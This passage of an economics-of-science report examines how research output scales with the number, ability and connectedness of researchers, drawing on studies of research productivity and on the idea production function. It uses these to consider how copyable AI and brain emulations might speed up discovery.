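# How scientific output scales with the number, ability, time and connectedness of researchers, and what this implies for AI and whole brain emulation

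## What is the claim, and how is scientific output measured?

Scientific output tends to rise with four inputs: the number of researchers, their ability, the time they spend on research, and how easily they exchange ideas. Economists and scholars of science have mostly studied these relations one at a time, to understand universities, firms and national growth. A smaller group of writers has used them to ask what would happen to discovery if some researchers were computer programs, which an owner could copy, speed up and link together in ways that are impossible with people.

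This report considers two kinds of program, whole brain emulations (WBEs) and other AI. A WBE is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking and behaviour. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's long-term effects, point out in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* that the builders of an emulation would not need to understand how general intelligence works, because they would be copying software that evolution has already produced. All other AI requires engineers to design intelligence themselves, at least in part. The non-WBE AI considered here does research tasks no better than capable human researchers, but its owners can copy it and run it fast.

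*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), sets a similar threshold. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Such a system could still fall well short of the best scientist in any field.

The border is less clear than these definitions suggest. In their first draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon gave a human brain running at 1,000 times its normal speed as a clear example of intelligence above the human level, and a reader disputed it. It makes sense to treat quality and speed separately, because an emulation of an average chemist running at 1,000 times normal speed would have the same ideas as an average chemist, but sooner.

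### The argument and its history

The argument has three steps.

1. More researchers, abler researchers, more hours of research and closer contact between researchers each lead to more discoveries.
2. Digital minds could increase all four. Their owners could copy the ablest of them onto any spare hardware, run them around the clock and at high speed, and let them share what they know.
3. Research could therefore go much faster than it does now, even if no digital mind ever had an idea beyond the reach of the best humans.

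The last clause separates this claim from the better-known idea of an intelligence explosion, in which human-level AI leads quickly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This claim is weaker and needs no such systems. The economist Robin Hanson built a model of this kind for emulations in 1998. According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the economy in that model doubles in months without any mind smarter than existing humans. This doubling time does not give a rate of discovery, because an economy can double by adding workers and machines that do familiar things.

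Salamon and Muehlhauser wrote about the research side in 2011. In an extended abstract from January of that year, Salamon (2011) listed four reasons to expect rapid change after the first human-level AI. The first was high serial speed, which means that a single line of thought runs fast, as opposed to many running side by side. Brains run at a fixed rate, whereas software can move to faster hardware as it becomes available. She thought this especially important if software was the bottleneck in AI, as most researchers suspected at the time. In that case, plenty of fast hardware would already exist when the first human-level AI worked.

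In November 2011, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote in *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog 2011) that he and his co-author were preparing a short academic overview and would post pieces of it on the forum LessWrong for comment. He listed "Factors in the speed of scientific progress" as one of 25 topics the article had to cover, and complained of having to squeeze whole fields into a paragraph or a sentence. The article's treatment of research effort is accordingly brief and consists mostly of a comparison with a ditch.

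Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that forecasters should look at progress per unit of effort instead of progress per year. If effort jumps, progress should jump in the same way. In their example, a man has to dig ten kilometres of ditch and digs 100 metres on the first day, so an observer predicts that he will need 100 days. That prediction fails when 20 more diggers with backhoes join him.

Muehlhauser and Salamon used the ditch analogy to forecast the *arrival* of digital minds, so the extra diggers at that stage were human. Under accelerated science, their draft lists more researchers in a richer world, new instruments such as brain scanners, drugs that might sharpen scientists' thinking, and better tools for collaboration. This list already comes close to the four inputs. A later part discusses what digital minds would do. Muehlhauser and Salamon concede that one more human-level mind would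 hardly matter in a world of seven billion, but argue that it matters that people could run the new mind faster and copy it, including its acquired skills. Muehlhauser announced the complete chapter, written for the Springer volume *The Singularity Hypothesis*, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, and had linked to a preprint by 31 March 2012.

Muehlhauser and Salamon argue for the second step of the argument and largely assume the first. They give reasons for their claims about speed and copying. For example, nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and software isn't bound by that limit. They also expressly decline to assume that computing hardware will keep improving at its old pace. But their step from effort to discoveries rests on the analogy of digging a ditch. Digging is easy to scale up because the last kilometre is no harder than the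 first, and 21 people can spread out along ten kilometres without getting in one another's way. One of the first readers objected that, as he understood it, each discovery required more research every year. The drafts contain no estimate of how output responds to effort, and without one nobody can say whether a thousandfold increase in research effort would speed up science a thousandfold, thirtyfold or hardly at all.

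### Elasticity and the idea production function

Economists describe that response by an elasticity, the percentage change in output for a 1 per cent change in an input, other things equal. If a country multiplies its researchers by ten and its rate of discovery rises by a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6, the elasticity is 0.75. At that elasticity, 1 per cent more researchers make about 0.75 per cent more discoveries, and twice as many researchers make about 1.7 times as many. An elasticity of 1 would mean that output rises in proportion to the input.

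Small differences between the exponent and 1 matter a lot when the multiples are large. With an exponent of 0.75, a hundredfold increase in researchers gives about 32 times the flow, and a tenfold increase in the flow takes about 21.5 times the researchers. If digging scaled the same way, the 21 diggers (without backhoes) would dig 9.8 times as fast as one man and finish in a little over ten days, instead of the under five days it would take if their speed rose in proportion to their number.

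Elasticity alone leaves out one thing, which is that discoveries change the conditions for later discoveries. Growth economists therefore use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the existing level of technology. In words: technology improves by a larger percentage each year when more research goes into it, and by a smaller percentage when technology is already advanced. In symbols:

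growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. S is the number of effective researchers, which is headcount adjusted for hours, ability and speed so that different kinds of research labour can be added together. The constant α sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the current flow of discoveries to research effort, and it falls below 1 when extra researchers duplicate one another's work or crowd one another. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast a given proportional improvement gets harder as A rises.

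MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With that β, doubling the technology level cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve to less than a fifth. Growth can hold steady only if research effort keeps rising, so that λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. If the number of researchers grows at 4 per cent a year, technology grows at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

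MacAskill and Moorhouse take both exponents from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who assumed λ = 0.75 and inferred β from economic history. A different λ would require a different β. With λ = 1, the same history gives β = 3.1, because any slowdown not caused by crowding has to come from ideas getting harder to find.

Numbers, hours, ability and speed all go into S, but connectedness has no symbol of its own. Better contact between researchers might raise α, by making everyone more productive, or λ, by reducing duplicated work. S can include digital minds only if we convert their work into a human equivalent. MacAskill and Moorhouse count AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. This is convenient, but it assumes that AI and enough remote researchers could replace each other, and it leaves out laboratory work.

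The equation also distinguishes the stock of technology accumulated so far, A, from the flow that researchers add to it each year. People often confuse the two, but ten times the flow does not mean ten times the stock. At 1.25 per cent a year, a century of progress multiplies the technology level by about 3.5, so ten years of research at ten times the present pace would make technology about 3.5 times as productive as it is today. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this enormous change "a century in a decade".

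### What to count

All of this treats discoveries as if someone could count them. Nobody can, so researchers count something else, and the choice affects the answer.

Papers are the easiest scientific output to count. Derek de Solla Price, who wrote an influential book on the growth of science, warned that research would run short of money and talent and that discovery would slow. Baker and Powell (2024) call this perhaps the most wrong forecast in the study of science, since output has exploded into "global mega-science". They are right if output is measured by publications. Muehlhauser and Salamon used the same measure as evidence of accelerated science when they wrote that world output had grown by a third between 2002 and 2007. But researchers must publish to keep their jobs, so the number of papers would rise roughly with the number of researchers even if the new papers contained very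 little. An elasticity near 1 for papers is therefore weak evidence about discoveries.

One remedy is to measure the range of concepts that papers cover. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes a method that takes 10,000 phrases from the titles of about 3,000 articles published in the same year and counts how many different phrases there are. A count of 8,000, for example, indicates a wide range of concepts, while a low count means that many authors are writing about the same things. Because the number of phrases sampled is fixed, the count does not rise merely because more people publish. But it does rise when researchers adopt a new word for an old idea, and it may not change when someone solves a famous old problem.

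Citations give some weight to quality, but they come years late and go disproportionately to authors who are already famous and to large fields, where more people can cite them. These flaws matter especially when estimating how ability affects output. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to citations as the most obvious evidence that exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. But a scientist with 100 times the citations of a colleague may not have added 100 times the knowledge, especially if a rival would have published the same result six months later.

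Patents are closer to practical use, but they exclude whatever the law does not protect, including theorems and most basic science. Companies also obtain patents to block competitors or to use in negotiations. A change in patent law can raise or lower the number of patents without any change in the amount of invention.

Growth economists usually prefer total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to measure A. It covers the whole economy, and papers that nobody needed do not raise it. But because TFP is a residual, it also includes the effects of better management and errors in the data. It may never reflect discoveries that have no market price, and many discoveries take decades to affect it.

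Physical measures avoid most of these troubles within one technology. The favourite is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years, or grows by 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), goes through what Bloom and his colleagues make of it. Growth has held at 35 per cent since 1971, but eighteen times as many people now work on it, so each of them seems to achieve one eighteenth as much. (Why this happens across so many fields is a question of its own.)

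The same figures support the opposite conclusion if one counts transistors instead of percentages. At that pace, a chip with 2,000 transistors gains about 840 in a year, and a chip with 20 million gains about 8.4 million. Eighteen times as many researchers now add 10,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year, so research appears to have become far more productive. Both calculations are correct, but the idea production function uses percentages because economists generally think users benefit from proportional improvements. Using absolute units would give a different β from the same data. A physical measure also covers only its own technology and doesn't show whether people have any use for the extra transistors.

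An elasticity for one measure of output therefore cannot simply be used as an elasticity for another. For example, a finding that a university with one per cent more staff publishes one per cent more papers is not an estimate of λ, which concerns technology.

### Correlation and cause

Even with a good measure of output, it is hard to tell whether more researchers cause more discoveries. The argument for digital minds assumes that adding a million researchers to the world would lead to discoveries, but most of the data come from places and periods in which nobody intervened. Rich countries have many scientists and many discoveries, but wealth pays for the scientists, and earlier discoveries helped to create the wealth. A field that has just had a breakthrough attracts newcomers, so headcount and output rise together even if the newcomers add nothing. Events that moved researchers for reasons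 unrelated to their science are better evidence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite one such case, the effect of German Jewish émigrés on invention in the United States.

The inputs also affect one another. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue that new ideas come mainly from luck, recombining old ideas and small improvements, and that the rate depends heavily on how sociable a population is, how faithfully people pass on what they know, and how much they differ. They also argue that a well-connected society makes its individual members more inventive, which may help explain why IQ scores have risen so much over time. They describe some of their evidence as preliminary. If they are even partly right, some of the statistical link between IQ and invention reflects connectedness rather than individual ability, and multiplying a gain from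 ability by a gain from connectedness counts part of the same effect twice.

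## Do more scientists produce proportionally more discoveries?

More scientists probably don't produce proportionally more discoveries. Most published estimates of λ, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to research effort, lie between 0.10 and 0.85. At those values, doubling the number of researchers while knowledge stayed at today's level would raise the rate of discovery by 7 to 80 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, which is near the top of the range.

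### Estimates from patents

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) compiles these estimates from earlier work. Samuel Kortum compared patents with research spending in US industries. Bronwyn Hall, Zvi Griliches and Jerry Hausman did the same for a panel of US manufacturing firms in the 1970s, as Griliches had done earlier with Ariel Pakes. Michael Porter and Scott Stern compared patents with the number of full-time researchers across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Yasser Abdih and Frederick Joutz tracked patents and research staff over several decades, and Gang Gong, Alfred Greiner and Willi Semmler fitted a standard growth model to the United States and Germany.

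| Study | Data | λ | Flow of discoveries with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kortum | Patents and research spending, US industries | 0.12 to 0.30 | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| Hall and others | Patents and research spending, US firms | 0.16 to 0.34 | 1.4 to 2.2 times |
| Pakes and Griliches | Patents and research spending, US firms | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| Abdih and Joutz | Patents and research staff over time | 0.21 | 1.6 times |
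| Gong and others | Growth of the US and German economies | 0.10 to 0.48 | 1.3 to 3.0 times |
| Porter and Stern | Patents and researchers, OECD countries | 0.20 to 0.85 | 1.6 to 7.1 times |

These studies measure somewhat different things, so averaging their estimates would be a mistake. When a whole industry doubles its research budget, part of the money goes on higher salaries, so the elasticity of output to spending is lower than its elasticity to the number of researchers. Estimates for single firms also miss the effects firms have on each other. A firm that beats a rival to a patent raises its own count but may not raise the total, while an idea that leaks out may help many competitors. Research budgets also change little from year to year, so errors in the data can easily be larger than the real changes and bias the estimate towards zero.

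The estimated exponent depends as much on the choice of equation as on the choice of data. Porter and Stern's simplest equations give 0.39 to 0.48. When they allow for ideas that spread between neighbours, trading partners and countries with a common language, the range falls to 0.20 to 0.36, while another set of equations with international spillovers gives values as high as 0.85. Besiroglu and colleagues use 0.4 in their illustrations. Their equation has a separate exponent for research equipment, so 0.4 describes the effect of adding people without adding laboratories or computers.

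### National productivity and a chess program

The total factor productivity (TFP) figures that growth economists prefer are nearly useless for estimating λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows why, using the same US data as Bloom and his colleagues. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by an average of 5.15 per cent a year and TFP by 1.41 per cent. When both series grow steadily, only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated, and here it is about 0.27. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8 fits about as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 3.7. The two series are so highly correlated (0.974) that 67 years of data provide about as much information on λ as three unrelated observations would.

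Erdil and colleagues estimated both exponents anyway and got a λ of 1.33, with a standard error (a measure of how far off an estimate may be by chance) of 0.82, so they could not rule out a λ of zero. They think the data don't particularly support the belief that a growing number of researchers drove US productivity, and that anyone who holds it must have other reasons. There are such reasons, since someone had to invent the things that made the economy more productive. But the productivity figures support neither the λ of 1 that Bloom and his colleagues assumed for their main estimate nor the 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use.

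The evidence from computer chess is clearer. Stockfish is a free chess program whose contributors propose changes and test them on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured its technology level by software efficiency, meaning how much less computation the program needs to play equally well. They counted a gain of 100 chess rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests completed per day. Between 2013 and 2024, testing did not simply rise along with efficiency, so they could estimate the two exponents separately.

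The best-fit λ is 0.392, with a standard error of 0.079, so values from about 0.24 to 0.55 are compatible with the data if the model is right. Doubling the amount of testing would speed up improvement by about 31 per cent. If testing had no effect, a result this strong would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

This is decent evidence for one program, but it has limits. The 0.392 figure is an elasticity for testing and only loosely one for people, because tests use computer time and one programmer can order a great many. Causation may also run from progress to testing. Contributors may test more when improvements look easy to find, as perhaps they did after 2020, when a small neural network suddenly made Stockfish much stronger. That would make the estimate too high, but it is too low if they test most when progress stalls. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside event that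 had changed only the amount of testing, but did not find a usable one.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated λ for four other areas of software, including computer vision and linear programming, using the number of publishing authors as the input. The central estimates range from 1.26 to 2.14, all above 1. But they had only a single measure of overall progress in each area and had to rely on prior assumptions. For computer vision, the 90 per cent range is 0.29 to 6.02, which includes nearly every value that anyone considers plausible. A broader pooling of published results by Sequeira and Neves, which Erdil and colleagues cite, found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs.

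### Duplicated work and races

One cause of diminishing returns is that researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Suppose a field has 100 open problems, all equally hard, and each of 100 researchers picks one at random and solves it within the year. Many will pick the same problem as somebody else, so together they will solve about 63. With 200 researchers the number rises to about 87. Doubling the headcount therefore raises output by 37 per cent, an elasticity of 0.45, although the newcomers are just as good as the others and the problems are no harder.

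Real researchers don't choose problems at random. They read one another's papers and avoid crowded topics, which reduces duplication, but they also chase the same fashionable topics, which increases it. A second solution can still be useful if it confirms the first or shows a better method. The example's result also depends on how many problems are open. With 10,000 problems instead of 100, the second hundred researchers would add nearly as much as the first. A λ measured in a small, mature field may therefore be too low for science as a whole.

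When teams race for the same result, scientists give nearly all the credit to whoever publishes first. Whether the race wastes effort depends on what the discovery requires. If it requires luck, and each team has the same small chance of success every month, two teams halve the expected wait and no effort is wasted. If it takes any team two years of steady work, a second team brings it forward by a few weeks at most. Most research probably requires both luck and steady work, so a race speeds up discovery, but less than in proportion to the added staff.

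### Recruiting less suited people

A country that wants many more scientists has to recruit people who would otherwise have done something else. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers will on average be worse at it. In the United States, the number of researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of researchers fell by about 49 per cent over that period, so six times as many people supplied only about three times as much research labour.

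No survey records research ability going back to 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. People who left research for other work had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that those close to leaving are less able than average. Pay among researchers also became more unequal, as one would expect if their abilities had become more varied. Ekerdt and Wu modeled how people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research, and estimated the spread of abilities that best reproduced these patterns. Nearly all of the estimated fall in average ability comes from the expansion of college education. The choice between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised the average, because a shrinking share of graduates went into research.

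In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu extend the period to 2021 and estimate the fall at 52.6 per cent. The statistical margin of error is only a few percentage points either way, but that assumes the model is correct. The estimate depends most on growing pay inequality among graduates, which can have causes unrelated to talent, such as firms bidding ever more for a few top employees.

Other evidence supports the direction of this effect but does not confirm its size. Ekerdt and Wu compared young Americans whom government surveys had followed from 1979 with those followed from 1997. Among those who became scientists or engineers, the later group had lower and more widely spread scores on a military aptitude test. Other workers' scores had not changed in this way. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received roughly 40 per cent fewer citations per year of patenting than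 those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the newer inventors could have had less experience or more to learn, rather than less ability. They also cite Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, who found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes after 2002.

Duplication gets worse as the *number* of researchers rises, whereas self-selection lowers their average ability when their *share* of the population rises. If a country's population and its research workforce both doubled, the new researchers would be as able as the existing ones, but researchers would still duplicate more of one another's work. In the idea production function, the number of effective researchers (S) is already adjusted for ability, so self-selection lowers S and does not change λ. Studies that only count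 researchers cannot separate the two effects, so they underestimate λ.

The distinction matters for digital minds because every copy of a program is as able as the first. Self-selection therefore doesn't apply to them, and a λ estimated from headcounts is too pessimistic in that respect. Copies would still duplicate each other's work, possibly more than people do, because copies that think alike may well pick the same problems.

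### Lotka's law and Price's law

Counts of papers show how unevenly scientists contribute. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists in an index of abstracts and of physicists in a history of their subject. He found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one, so for every 100 authors with a single paper there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About six in ten authors write only one paper, but a few very productive authors raise the mean to about 3.2, assuming nobody writes more than 100.

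Derek de Solla Price later proposed a simpler rule: half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors. In a field of 1,000 scientists, about 32 would write as many papers as the other 968. Price concluded that the total number of scientists rises roughly as the square of the number of good ones, so a country that wants twice as many good scientists needs four times as many scientists in total. If only the good ones made discoveries, λ for headcount would be 0.5.

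Suppose that the field of 1,000 takes on 968 more people who are just like its less productive members. Headcount nearly doubles and the number of papers rises by half, an elasticity of about 0.6. But if the field could somehow recruit 1,000 people with the same mix of talent as before, including 32 stars, the number of papers would double. A very uneven distribution therefore does not cause diminishing returns by itself. It makes the result depend heavily on who joins, and an employer who can't recognise future stars in advance has to hire widely to get them. (How much of the difference between scientists comes from ability is a matter for a later section.)

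Price's rule also cannot be right at every scale. In a field of 1,000 people, it implies that about 32 write half the papers. If two identical fields of that size are combined, about 64 of the 2,000 people write half the papers, but the rule implies about 45. The rule describes how concentrated output is at a given size and is a poor guide to what happens when the size changes.

Papers also don't show who did the work. The head of a large laboratory may sign 30 papers a year because students and technicians ran the experiments, and well-known scientists attract money, assistants and invitations to collaborate. If the 968 less productive scientists left, the other 32 would soon publish much less. Additional average scientists contribute more than their own papers suggest when they help the most productive scientists publish more, and less when they compete with them for equipment and grants.

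### Soviet mathematicians and émigré chemists

Two episodes in which politics moved scientists across borders come closer to an experiment, and at first sight they give opposite answers.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of whom settled in the United States. They had worked largely cut off from the West and had concentrated on some fields, such as differential equations. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (George Borjas and Kirk Doran, 2012) compares American mathematicians before and after 1992 by how much their earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities. Those whose work overlapped heavily began to publish less than the others. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper of the very highest impact. The newcomers'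 papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total had grown much.

After the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities in April 1933, some chemists emigrated to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) compared US inventors' patenting in these émigrés' research fields with their patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. To test whether the émigrés had simply gone into fields where American chemistry was about to grow rapidly, they also predicted the émigrés' fields from the earlier work of all dismissed chemists, wherever they ended up, and again found a substantial increase.

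Much of the contrast comes from limits on jobs and journal space. American universities in the 1990s had a roughly fixed number of mathematics posts, and the leading journals had a fixed number of pages. A department that hired a Soviet mathematician often did so instead of hiring an American. The number of paid mathematicians in the country therefore rose by much less than the number of arrivals, and a study of this kind cannot show what would have happened if it had risen by the same amount. Borjas and Doran's result is good evidence of competition for jobs and journal space, but weak evidence that mathematics was running short of problems.

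The chemists arrived in a country whose chemical industry could expand. A company that saw profit in a new class of compounds could hire more chemists, and patent offices do not limit how many patents they grant. The émigrés also brought expertise that was scarce in the United States and that other people could build on. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found that most of the increase came from inventors who were new to these fields, while inventors already working there did not become more productive. The fields grew because they could take in newcomers. In neither study did the arrival of foreign experts make established researchers more productive, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

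Both studies compare fields with one another, so neither shows how much total output changed. If an inventor moved into an émigré's field from another branch of chemistry, his patents there count as a gain, but the patents he would have obtained in his old field are not subtracted. National invention may therefore have risen by less than the 31 per cent figure suggests. In mathematics, people who left the Soviet specialities may have done good work elsewhere, which would make the overall loss smaller than it appears.

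Neither study gives a value of λ. The émigré chemists were few, so counting them as ordinary additions to the workforce would imply an elasticity far above 1 from a 31 per cent rise in patents. But they were university researchers with rare knowledge, and the industry that took up their ideas paid for many more chemists to develop them.

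## Why has progress not sped up as the number of scientists grew?

The United States does about 23 times as much research as it did in the 1930s, but its total factor productivity grows somewhat more slowly than it did then. Duplication and crowding cannot fully account for this, because even with λ at only 0.4, a 23-fold rise in effort should have made growth about 3.5 times as fast. The usual explanation is that technology gets harder to improve as it advances, an effect that β measures.

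### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Most of the evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), who calculated research productivity for the US economy and for several narrower cases. The final version, published in 2020, reached the same conclusion. Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers working on it. To estimate that number, they usually divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of male college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Less able researchers tend to earn less, so hiring them adds less to the count.

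Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in nearly every case they examined. Many growth models assume that it is constant. If it were, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing by the same percentage every year, and doubling their number would double the growth rate.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
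| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23 times | 41 times | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 times | 18 times | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 52 times | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 19 times | 6.3 |
| Cotton yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11 times | 4 times | 2.5 |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6 times | 12 times | 6.8 |
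| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 times | 5 times | – |
| Breast cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 16 times | 23 times | – |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 times | 25 times | – |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 4 times | 9 times | 1.1 |

The measured increase in chip research depends on whose budgets one includes. It is 8-fold if each company's R&D counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and 26-fold under one broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

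Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on better seeds grew much faster. Research productivity looks better if one also counts research on pesticides and other crop protection. Research effort on corn then rises only fivefold, and the productivity of that research falls by a factor of 12 instead of 52. For cotton, research productivity rises slightly.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved and effort by the number of publications or clinical trials on a disease. They used years because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade rather than a steady percentage. In 1985, each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 to just over one. But the figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research productivity in a field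 can rise before it falls.

The data on firms are the least convincing, because a company's sales can grow for many reasons other than research. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When they included those cases and assumed 1 per cent growth, research productivity still fell by a factor of about 8 over three decades.

The study's conclusion depends on both the national total and the narrow cases, because either could mislead on its own. If the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, research productivity could fall for the whole economy while holding steady for each product. The falls in single technologies make that unlikely. Every technology could also run into diminishing returns while inventors keep progress going by starting new ones, as electricity followed steam. But then the national figure should have stayed steady, and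 it fell by a factor of 41. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020) used the same method and found the pattern outside the United States too.

### A higher level of technology, not faster growth

With λ = 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. For the US economy that is about 5 per cent divided by 1.5 per cent, or a little over 3. For chips it is 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2.

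Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the overall economy, even though chips have the lowest β in the study. This is because chips improved enormously, and even a small β has a large effect when A rises a millionfold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying for more research because demand for better chips grew so fast.

With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, research effort that grows by 4.3 per cent a year sustains technology growth of about 1.3 per cent a year. The long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. In the model, this is why progress has not sped up. If research effort stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but its growth rate would halve within about 31 years.

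If the number of effective researchers suddenly rises tenfold and then keeps growing at 4.3 per cent a year, technology growth immediately becomes 5.6 times as fast. But as technology advances beyond its old path, further gains get harder and growth slows again.

| Years after the increase | Technology growth per year | Technology relative to its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.4 times |
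| 20 | 2.4% | 1.6 times |
| 50 | 1.6% | 1.9 times |
| Long run | 1.3% | 2.05 times |

A permanent tenfold increase in researchers eventually raises the *level* of technology to 10^(0.75/2.4), or about 2.05, times what it would have been, but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. This lead equals about 54 years of progress at the old pace, which is also how long the number of researchers would have taken to grow tenfold at 4.3 per cent a year. A lasting increase in the growth rate would require research effort to keep growing faster. If effort grew by 20 per cent a year, technology could grow by about 6 per cent a year.

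Economists know the size of this long-run gain better than how fast it arrives, because national productivity data let them estimate only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.4 and β 1.28, the ratio and the long-run gain would not change, but after ten years technology would be only 18 per cent ahead of its old path, compared with 41 per cent in the table.

The gain also varies greatly between fields. With λ = 1, a permanent tenfold increase in research would eventually raise corn yields by 38 per cent, but the number of transistors on a chip by a factor of 100,000. The second figure cannot be taken literally, since transistors cannot shrink for ever, but the comparison shows that a single β for all of technology hides large differences.

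Steady growth over so many decades is odd. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that disputes Bloom's conclusion, it would be an incredible coincidence if the effects of every policy and event in history added up to a constant rate. A positive β can explain part of this. When a boom pushes technology ahead of its long-run path, further gains get harder and growth slows, and after a bad decade growth recovers. But this doesn't explain why research effort has also grown so steadily.

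### Why improvements get harder

The exponent β describes the increasing difficulty but not its cause. The simplest explanation is that researchers try the easiest and most promising ideas first, so the remaining ones take more work. This would affect any researcher, human or digital. The cancer figures suggest that the difficulty does not rise steadily, perhaps because a new method can make more easy ideas available.

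New researchers also have to learn more and more before they can add something new, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones (2009), who made this argument and found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. A later start by itself explains little of the 41-fold fall in research productivity. If training ended at 30 instead of 25, a career that lasts until 65 would be only an eighth shorter. Narrower specialisation may matter more, because several people then have to pool what one person used to know.

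An owner of digital minds could train one and copy it, as Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed out, so the burden of knowledge would slow digital minds much less than it slows people. A β estimated from human research is too pessimistic for digital minds to the extent that it reflects the time it takes to train people. Nobody seems to know how much of β is due to training time.

In large fields, attention may also stay on established papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields with many new papers each year, the same papers remain the most cited, and authors have trouble getting published, read and cited unless they refer to those papers. Chu and Evans also found that new papers in large fields rarely disrupt existing work. New papers that do become highly cited don't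 gain attention gradually.

The explanation is plausible, since nobody can read everything in a large field and readers fall back on what they already know. But fields tend to grow as they age, so age could be the cause instead. A young field may try many approaches and settle on a good one, which then attracts newcomers. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans say they cannot rule this out. If size is the cause, the effect belongs mostly to λ, because it depends on how many people publish at the same time. Large numbers of digital researchers could then make the problem worse, unless they read more widely than people do.

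Bloom and colleagues mention two possible explanations besides a shortage of ideas, both of which governments could address. Established companies may be spending more of their R&D money on defending their market position, and cuts in basic research may have made applied research less productive.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, seemed to find separate evidence of a slowdown. They scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on the CD index, which runs from −1 to 1. A later work that cites a paper but none of that paper's references counts as 1, because its author apparently no longer needs the older literature. A later work that cites both the paper and its references counts as −1, and one that cites only the paper's references counts as 0. A paper's score is the average of these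 values five years after publication. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while a famous physics paper by Kohn and Sham, which built on earlier work, scores −0.22. Average scores fell over time in all the broad fields of science and technology.

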